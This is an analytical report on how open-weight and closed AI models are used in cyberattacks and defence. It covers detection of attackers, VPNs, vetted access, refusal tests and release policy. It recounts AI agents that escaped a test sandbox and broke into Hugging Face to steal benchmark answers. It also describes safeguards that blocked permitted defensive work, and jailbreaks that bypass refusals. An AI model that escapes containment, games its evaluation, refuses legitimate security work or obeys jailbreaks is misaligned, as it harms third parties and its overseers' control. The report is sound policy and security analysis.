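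Only the university experiment is confirmed to have run its model locally. The other open-weight models either ran on a hosted service or were accessed in an unknown way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was used in both campaigns against websites, is far too large for a personal computer. Agent Community's *DeepSeek's Cheap Agents Go Local* (2026) lists 552 billion core parameters and another 196 billion for memory. Even with 4-bit weights, the full model would need about 374 GB.

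Open-weight models may have played a part in break-ins at large companies. According to Sela, the agent that ran attacks from start to finish used an open-weight model. If that agent gained the access at the Fortune 500 company or the airline, then an open-weight model broke into some part of a major company. NorForge's records also suggest that open-weight models were used to break into the websites of Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, if NorForge identified the models correctly.

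It is much harder to show that an attack happened because of an open model. The attacker in Sela's case also had Claude Opus 4.6, which directed the campaign and broke into some targets directly. Without DeepSeek, the attacker could have given Claude more of the work, but would have paid more. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as the Claude model it matched. The ratio may be different for whole attacks, but a large difference in price would have forced the attacker to try fewer companies.

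Low prices could therefore have caused some of the breaches, even though the attackers could have carried out any one of them with another model. If a large company was one of many targets on a list, an attacker with a smaller budget might never have reached it. Low prices would matter much less to an attacker who had singled that company out.

There is also no public evidence that any of these open-weight agents entered a major company's internal network and defeated a security team trying to stop it. Attacks on the known large victims reportedly reached side websites or a supplier's site, or gained access of unknown depth. But victims have good reasons to reveal as little as possible, so there could be a worse case that isn't public.

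### How cases come to light

Researchers learned about most of these attacks through exposed servers. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself opened a file server from the operator's home folder, which revealed his logs, passwords and target lists. Gambit obtained the working server of the attacker it studied. NorForge searched the internet for exposed control panels of one particular program and found more than 20 that seemed to belong to criminals. The search could only have found people who used that program and left the panel open.

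Companies that run the models have found other cases, including the espionage campaign, which Anthropic found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of Anthropic's investigations. A provider can see what its customers asked for, including in attacks that failed before they reached a victim. But its records cover only its own customers, so a study based on them can't show how many attackers use other models.

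An attacker who runs a model locally leaves no records with a provider. The victim can still record the attacker's actions on its own network, but it usually can't tell from them whether the commands came from a local model, a hosted one or a person. Travis Lanham, founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that an attacker running GLM-5.2 locally could work with "zero visibility to any provider or defender", which is right about the provider but overstated about the defender.

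This makes local models look rarer than they are. If $L$ is the share of attacks that use a local model, $d_L$ is the chance that such an attack becomes known as an AI attack, and $d_H$ is the same chance for a hosted model, then

$$\text{local share of known cases} = \frac{L\,d_L}{L\,d_L + (1-L)\,d_H}$$

If half of all AI attacks used local models, and 10% of those became known compared with 30% of attacks using hosted models, local models would make up only a quarter of the known cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

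Attackers' exposed servers provide a partial check, since they can reveal a local model as easily as a hosted one. The servers in Unit 42's and Gambit's cases both pointed to hosted services, but two operators are far too few to estimate how common hosted models are among such attackers. Even if three-quarters of them used local models, the chance that both of these operators used hosted ones would be one in 16.

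Attackers have practical reasons to prefer hosted services. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that open models are cheaper than closed ones but can be harder to set up. A hosting company removes most of that difficulty for a low price. Unless the company intervenes, an attacker gains little except privacy from buying machines.

The attackers who value privacy most are also the least likely to leave a server unsecured. A skilled group that has spent months preparing to break into one bank has more reason and more ability to run its own model than a thief working through a list of online shops. Recorded incidents are therefore better evidence about careless attackers who want many victims than about the careful ones, who are the most dangerous to a well-defended company.

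## Access routes and what a VPN changes

Most of the attackers whose servers leaked had used hosted models, so a company could in principle have monitored them and cut them off. A more careful attacker would choose a route that no company can monitor or cut off. A VPN affects only some access routes.

### What each provider can see and stop

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running the model itself has to do its own logging, monitoring and access control. This is advice for legitimate companies, but it also means that nobody supervises an attacker who runs the model.

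A company that rents out servers knows who pays, how much computing they use and roughly where their traffic goes, but it doesn't normally inspect what they run. It can shut a machine down if a victim complains. A hosting company that instead runs an open-weight model for its customers and returns the answers handles every request, so it could filter them as the developer of a closed model does.

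| Access route | Who can read the requests | Who can cut the user off | What a VPN changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | Only the user | Nobody | Nothing |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Normally only the user | The server company | Where the renter seems to be |
| Foreign hosted service | The foreign company | The foreign company | Where the user seems to be, if the company checks |
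| Closed model with restrictions | The developer | The developer | Where the user seems to be |

A foreign hosted service has nearly the same powers as an American one, so the practical difference is whether it uses them. The operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek through its hosted service, and Unit 42 describes DeepSeek as having minimal safety controls. Zhipu didn't intervene in Epoch AI's browser trial, though it had been more careful before it released GLM-5.3's weights. According to Axios, it set up tiered access for selected security partners during the two-week delay before the release. Once the weights were out, Zhipu could no longer keep anyone from using the model by restricting its own service.

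The developer of a closed model keeps its controls for as long as it offers the model. Anthropic warns users whose requests seem to break its rules and bans accounts for repeated violations, regardless of where the user is. It also bans accounts for signing up from an unsupported location.

### What a VPN changes

A request to an online service arrives with an internet address, from which the service can estimate the user's country. With a VPN, the service receives the address of the VPN company's server instead. The VPN doesn't change the model's abilities or filters. An attacker who has already downloaded the model doesn't need an online service to run it, so a VPN makes no difference to using it. A VPN might still hide where an attack on a company comes from, but attackers could do that long before they had AI.

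On a closed service, a VPN weakens location blocks but doesn't remove identity checks, filters on requests, or monitoring of behaviour over time. The operator in Zhuhai had obscured the origin of his requests to Western models, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had still refused requests that broke its policies. It also said it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign because of continued attempts. OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings.

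As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker using a closed model needs an account, answers that get past the filters, and enough time before the provider bans the account. If the chances of these are 30%, 20% and 50%, the attacker gets useful help 3% of the time. A VPN might raise the chance of getting an account to 90%, which would bring the total to 9%.

Suppose also that the attacker's chance of breaching a particular company is 1.2% with the closed model, 0.9% with an open-weight one and 0.3% with no AI. All these numbers are invented.

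| What the attacker has if the closed model doesn't work out | Chance of a breach without a VPN | Chance with a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.327% | 0.381% |
| The open-weight model | 0.909% | 0.927% |

The VPN adds 0.054 percentage points for an attacker with no other AI and 0.018 for one who also has the open-weight model. Downloading that model adds 0.582 points even without a VPN, more than ten times as much as the VPN does.

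This result depends on the closed model being only slightly better than the open-weight one. If the closed model gave the attacker a 10% chance of a breach, the VPN would add about 0.55 percentage points, even with the open-weight model as a fallback. Location blocks therefore matter most when closed models are much more capable than open-weight ones and their filters are weak.

A risk assessment should treat a location block as a measure that slows attackers and stops some attempts. A company shouldn't assume that attackers in an unsupported country have no access to closed models, or that a VPN itself gives them new hacking abilities.

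### VPN use as evidence

VPN use is also poor evidence of bad intent, because most people use VPNs for ordinary reasons. Employers require them for remote work, and travellers use them on hotel networks. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and that 90% of the attackers and 20% of everyone else use a VPN. Then

$$P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{VPN}) = \frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 999{,}900} \approx 0.00045$$

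or about one in 2,200. Banning every VPN user would inconvenience 90 attackers and lock out almost 200,000 other people.

Behaviour can be far more informative. If half the attackers repeatedly asked for help breaking into systems they didn't own, and only one in 1,000 other users seemed to do so, about one flagged user in 21 would be an attacker. That proportion is too low to justify automatic bans, but a reviewer could manage the list of about 1,050 accounts.

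Location checks also wrongly flag people who have nothing to hide. OpenAI says users in supported countries sometimes see an error placing them in an unsupported one, for example after they return from a trip. In October 2026, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026) reported complaints from users, some of them in Russia, that Anthropic had closed their accounts because of VPNs. Anthropic had not announced a policy change. The VPN explanation comes from the users themselves, who often can't know which signal caused a ban.

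### Ownership, nationality and identity

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that firms from restricted regions were still using the company's services despite its location rules, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. Since September 2025, Anthropic has therefore also barred organisations controlled from places such as China, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

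Anthropic said it was concerned that governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies would use Claude to develop military applications or train competing models. The rule might hinder a state's contractors, but it does little to protect a business from ordinary criminals such as ransomware gangs, which have no parent company.

Enforcement has remained difficult. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) says that Anthropic stepped up detection after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had continued to use Claude. People also resell access without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

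The American government briefly tried to restrict access by nationality. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic dated 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, could use the company's Mythos or Fable models. The government reportedly acted because of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities.

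Anthropic couldn't tell at short notice which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The more widely used Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Even a perfect location check wouldn't have helped, because it couldn't distinguish a German engineer in Boston from an American at the next desk. The developer of a closed model can cut off every user, including defenders, as Anthropic did here.

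Identity checks are a more direct way to find out who is using a model. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company is introducing them for a few uses. Individuals may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A VPN doesn't help someone pass these checks. They make a ban harder to evade and give investigators a name, though they can't reveal what someone intends to do.

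### Vetted access

Developers increasingly combine identity checks with different levels of access. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. GPT-5.5 refused approved defenders less often, though OpenAI still restricted requests that could enable real-world harm.

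Anthropic started with a much smaller group. About 50 partners received Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more in June. By October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) stated that its generally available models blocked most cyber work, and offered security professionals three levels of reduced blocking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms:

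| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

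In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It generally keeps records of approved users' requests to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. Applicants must also confirm that they protect their accounts with measures such as a second proof of identity, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

Government testers benchmarked closed models with the outer filters off. A testing firm that passes vetting can use nearly the full ability measured this way, though the model may still refuse some of its requests. Those scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what a legitimate security team can use.

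### What open-weight models refuse

Anthropic restricts exploit development to an access tier that individuals cannot join. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would do this work for anyone who asked. The model refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%.

GLM-5.2 did refuse most of a separate set of 30 requests that CAISI wrote to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. These covered activities such as sabotage and avoiding detection. Published methods for getting round refusals mostly made the model's answers less detailed.

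The two results are compatible because the model seems to respond more to the stated purpose than to the work requested. An authorised tester and a thief may need the same exploit, and the thief has no reason to reveal their purpose. A model that refused every such task would also be useless to the tester. A developer with a hosted service can try to tell the two apart by checking identities and monitoring their activity over time, but refusal training can only teach a model to respond to what is in the conversation.

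The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a risk-management group. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the same test. An ordinary user can therefore get much more hacking help from GLM-5.2, even though the two models were only months apart in ability.

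Other open-weight models haven't done much better. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved taking programs apart, but not consistently enough to affect the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in the joint British and American assessment.

All these tests measured the models with their refusals intact, so they show the most protection that a downloaded copy is likely to offer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that Zhipu's hosted service might behave differently. Zhipu can add filters to its hosted service, but AISI notes that it can't add them to every copy once the weights are public.

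Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that when Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks". These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The developers can at least block them for every user at once.

### Does a refusal prevent harm?

If a closed model refuses to help, an attacker may give up, continue without AI or turn to another model. The last possibility, displacement, is the main reason to doubt that refusals achieve much. The benefit of a refusal is

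$$\text{benefit} = P_{\text{closed}} - \left[d\,P_{\text{open}} + (1-d)\,P_{\text{none}}\right]$$

where $d$ is the share of refused attackers who move to an open-weight model, the others continue without AI, and each $P$ is the chance of a breach with that option. On the invented figures used for the VPN, 1,000 attempts with the closed model lead to 12 breaches. If every attacker moves to the open-weight model, the refusals prevent three of them. If half do, they prevent six, and if nobody does, nine.

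So some of the benefit remains as long as the alternative is weaker, though displacement can remove two-thirds of it. But the closed model's developer can no longer monitor the attackers who leave. If monitoring and timely bans could have stopped more than a quarter of the 12 breaches, sending all the attackers to an unmonitored open-weight model would lead to more breaches than letting them stay.

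A developer can refuse requests and monitor users at the same time, and refusals can help it find attackers. OpenAI's systems flagged the account in the Zhuhai case because the user kept trying after being refused. An attacker who leaves after the first refusal gives the developer much less evidence.

The Zhuhai case is nevertheless probably an example of displacement. Unit 42 believes that the Western providers' controls likely led the operator to choose the most permissive model for his unattended attacks. He may have had other reasons, since he also set up several other Chinese models and appeared to be comparing the options. The agent he chose breached nobody, which fits the view that refusals reduced the harm. But nobody knows whether OpenAI's model would have done better against the same targets, and he broke into other systems by hand. He also appears to have used OpenAI's Codex in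 the folders where he developed exploits, but no chat logs survived, so its contribution is unknown.

His alternative, DeepSeek, could also have kept records of his requests or closed his account. For a victim, a foreign service that doesn't intervene may be little better than a local model, but the service could still intervene later.

Displacement can also happen within one company's range of models. The thief who attacked online retailers fell back on Claude Opus 4.6 when newer models refused. Anthropic sometimes makes this switch itself. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how Opus 5.5's safeguards interrupted his session and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. The user then gets less help, but Anthropic can still see the requests. Strict safeguards on the newest model won't prevent an attack if an older model is still good enough for it.

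Refusals also push defenders to other models. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, but then its safeguards stopped the work, even though Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems. He finished with GLM-5.3 on a European hosting service.

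Vetted access could make displacement more selective. Van de Meer applied for it and could continue his security work the same day. Someone planning to attack a company is less likely to hand over a passport. Vetting works only if honest users find the process worth the trouble, and a developer with one small project may reasonably decide that switching models is easier.

The benefit of refusing also shrinks as open-weight models improve. If attackers using the open-weight model in the example succeeded in 11 of every 1,000 attempts instead of nine, refusals that sent all attackers to that model would prevent only one breach per 1,000 attempts. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic's restriction kept that ability from most attackers for only about four months.

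## Open models in defence and the dispute over release

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, which also kept it from most defenders. Releasing an open-weight model makes it available to both attackers and defenders. Whether that makes a major company less safe depends on what attackers gain and what the company's security team and software suppliers gain.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

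In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible or which model the agents used.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses for the public. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions, then broke in and took them from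 its production database.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours, when a skilled person would have needed weeks.

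This is strong evidence that a frontier model can get deep inside a real technology company that monitors its network. The models didn't have the source code of the systems they attacked. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, but only after they had reached the production database. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

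One intrusion can't show how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. Hugging Face is much smaller than a major bank, and it processes datasets that strangers upload, a risk few banks take. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August investigation identified the unreleased model as the main attacker, so the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol might not have managed the intrusion alone.

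The case is even weaker evidence of what an open-weight model could do. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 gives results on ExploitGym itself, which has 869 tasks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 and GLM-5.2 solved 39, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of OpenAI's two models, solved 293. GLM-5.3, which came out a month after the intrusion, solved fewer than half as many tasks as Sol.

An open-weight model helped with the defence. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial services, including Claude Opus and Fable according to DeepLearning.AI, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. It finished in hours an analysis that would usually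 take days.

Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis, but the company's own AI-assisted monitoring gave the first warning. A closed model without the block might have done the analysis just as well. Commey notes that nobody published a comparison on the same records, so GLM-5.2's contribution is unknown.

Vetted access could have removed the block, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards. But a company has to arrange it before an attack. Anthropic aims to review incident responders' applications in two days, but even that is a long time during an intrusion. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on the company's own hardware. It also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

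Smaller firms may not have suitable hardware. A reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. That is plausible, since the model's 753 billion parameters need about 377 GB of memory at 4 bits each.

### Writing detection rules

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) compares 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on a more routine defensive job. Each model received 50 tasks. In every task, the model read reports on how attackers behave, searched a company's simulated logs for signs of that behaviour, and wrote a rule to detect it in future.

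The score runs from 0 to 1, and the final rule accounts for 65% of it. Some of the results were:

| Model | Access | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open-weight | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 0.68 | $10 |
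| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 0.27 | $0.51 |

The top scores in the table are best read as a tie, because another run of GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third. The difference in cost is much clearer, since a security team could run GLM-5.3-Flash on about 25 times as many tasks as Claude Opus 5 for the same money.

These results depend on giving the models enough time. The benchmark originally limited models to 70 messages per task, and a model that reaches that limit scores zero, even for steps it has completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it finished them all, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. A team preparing rules in advance can allow the extra time more easily than one in the middle of an attack.

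The benchmark also makes open-weight models look better than they are, because it never runs the rules that models submit. When Garg and colleagues ran them, the median closed model scored 0.71 and the median open-weight model 0.57. The best models were closer, with Grok 4.6 scoring 0.78 among closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro scoring 0.75 among open-weight ones. A defender who chooses the right open-weight model therefore gives up little performance, though a careless choice could result in much worse rules.

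GLM-5.3-Flash's rules were good, but they caught 85% of the relevant events on average, not all of them, and 68% of the events they flagged were correct. Someone still has to sort the real alarms from the false ones and respond.

Qwen3.8-27B's result is encouraging for small firms because a model of that size fits on one gaming graphics card. The model did far better than gpt-oss-20b, so size alone doesn't explain which local models are useful. Axios reports that in other defensive tests, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that a larger model, GLM-5.2, matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

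In the risk models, the stage that limited the hypothetical criminal group was finishing the attack before the defenders reacted. Better detection could lower an attacker's chance of doing this, but nobody has measured how much defenders at a real company lower that chance by using an open-weight model.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before open-weight models caught up. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and Zhipu was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, giving defenders a head start of about 20 weeks.

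Finding a flaw doesn't protect a company until the software's developer fixes it and the company installs the fix. If a partner finds a flaw six weeks into those 20 and the developer needs eight weeks to fix it, customers have six weeks left to install the fix. A company that installs updates every month will do so in time, but one that updates its industrial systems once a year has about a 12% chance of updating them in those six weeks.

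A company that is slow to install fixes could even end up worse off. Attackers can study each published fix to locate the flaw, and GLM-5.3 turned some browser fixes into exploits in two days or less. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, publishing the fix endangers everyone who doesn't install it.

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to transform attack and defence within months (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They told business leaders to install updates faster and said they were particularly concerned about operational systems with long update cycles.

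The agencies also recommended replacing unsupported systems, disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be online, tightening access and rehearsing for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Much of it would help even a company that can't update quickly. For example, an old machine is harder to attack if nobody can reach it from the internet, whatever model the attacker has.

It is unclear how much protection the head start has provided. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement described progress in collecting and ranking flaws but gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented. The figure of 10,000 flaws also counts only discoveries. A better measure would be the number of large companies that had installed the resulting fixes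 by the end of August.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey built a mathematical model that compares four policies a developer could choose: keeping an AI model on a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with almost none.

If the developer withholds the weights, people can still obtain an equally useful model in other ways, such as theft or a foreign release. Sophisticated attackers do so at a rate $\lambda_S$ per year and ordinary defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$. The average delay is one divided by the rate. After $t$ years, the expected ability that an immediate release would have added for group $i$ is

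$$\text{gain}_i = q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where $q_i$ is how useful the AI model is to that group and $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

Commey uses illustrative annual rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average delays of about 13 and 17 months if the AI model is withheld. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still be waiting, so releasing a model equally useful to both would help defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still be waiting, so withholding the model would mostly hold back attackers.

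Opportunistic attackers may have no other way to get a comparable model, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. Releasing a model can therefore increase the total number of attacks even if it narrows the gap between defenders and sophisticated attackers.

The same approach gives the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

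$$P(\text{protected in time}) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the head start in years and $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place. With $\lambda_S$ at 0.95, the results are:

| Average time to put protection in place | Two-week head start | 20-week head start |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 36% | 92% |
| Just under five months | 9% | 53% |
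| One year | 4% | 27% |

The middle row uses Commey's rate, and the other two use rates invented for comparison. A 20-week head start helps an organisation that acts within a month much more than one that takes a year.

Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then release the weights. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, and release with minimal safeguards is last. But the ranking changes with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of them, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Permanent control, for example, was best in 8% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32% with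 a wider one.

Permanent control was best in 2.5% of the cases where opportunistic attackers did the least harm and in 38% of those where they did the most. Two people who agree about the delays could therefore still disagree about release because they expect different amounts of this harm.

The capability lag measures how long it takes for an equally good open-weight model to come out, but a particular hospital or ransomware gang may need much longer to put that model to use. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The actual delays for defenders and attackers are among six quantities that Commey says nobody has measured. Others include the time defenders need to turn access into working protection, the harm from attackers who act only because a model is freely available, and how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work. The Hugging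 Face case provides a single observation of such blocking.

A major company can often get vetted access to the best closed models, so an open-weight release adds less to its defences than to those of its smaller suppliers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A release could make the company's own network slightly less safe while making its suppliers safer. The overall effect on the company would depend on whether an attacker targeted it directly or went through a supplier.

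### What two weeks bought

Zhipu had to make this choice with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws. According to the model card, the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could apparently still pay to use the model through Zhipu's own service, since DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and prices at launch.

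Zhipu said the release would help defenders, who it said needed an "open shield". According to Axios, Zhipu claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These are real defensive uses, but two weeks gave the maintainers little time to act on the results. At Commey's baseline rates, a selected defender would have had a 9% chance of putting protection in place before the release.

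The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude's full protections. Claude was tested as a hosted service with extra filters, so the comparison partly reflects a disadvantage that no open-weight developer can remove.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded three days after the announcement by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which made the warning more credible but also more awkward for the company to give.

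Zhipu went ahead with the release after acknowledging that it wouldn't be able to control how people used the copies. The model's page on Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Some people and automated systems download a model repeatedly, so the download figure isn't a count of users.

### The arguments over release

The argument for caution is that AISI and SaferAI found weak refusals in open-weight models, and that a release cannot be undone. A developer therefore has to judge the risks correctly before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

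Defenders also benefit from the permanence of open weights, because no company can withdraw a model they rely on or block it in an emergency. Responding to the intrusion in OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. His company's business depends on open models, but it had also just needed one. The case supports his view that defenders should have models they control, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have them too, because a developer could give vetted defenders a copy without publishing it.

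Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the debate over restricting the best closed models is already out of date because open-weight models are good enough for ordinary hacking. He thinks governments should put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into improving security. He points to the man who compromised at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which was still a frontier model by June. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations between them.

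Uren's argument is persuasive for poorly defended targets. But his claim that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer is doubtful, because the 35-billion-parameter version did poorly in Booz Allen's tests. "Moot" is too strong for well-defended companies. OpenAI's newest models can take over a hardened network, and no open-weight model has publicly matched that. Restricting OpenAI's models still delays attackers who need that level of ability, even if only by months.

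Lambert thought the warnings about open-weight models were exaggerated. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the danger. In his reassessment at the end of October, he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word, though he took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working.

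In April he had given more weight to the lag. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a "total blessing" because it allowed time to monitor the frontier while keeping open models available. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than that. Its release also can't show what would have happened if everyone had received Mythos in April, because by August defenders had spent more than four months using it to find flaws.
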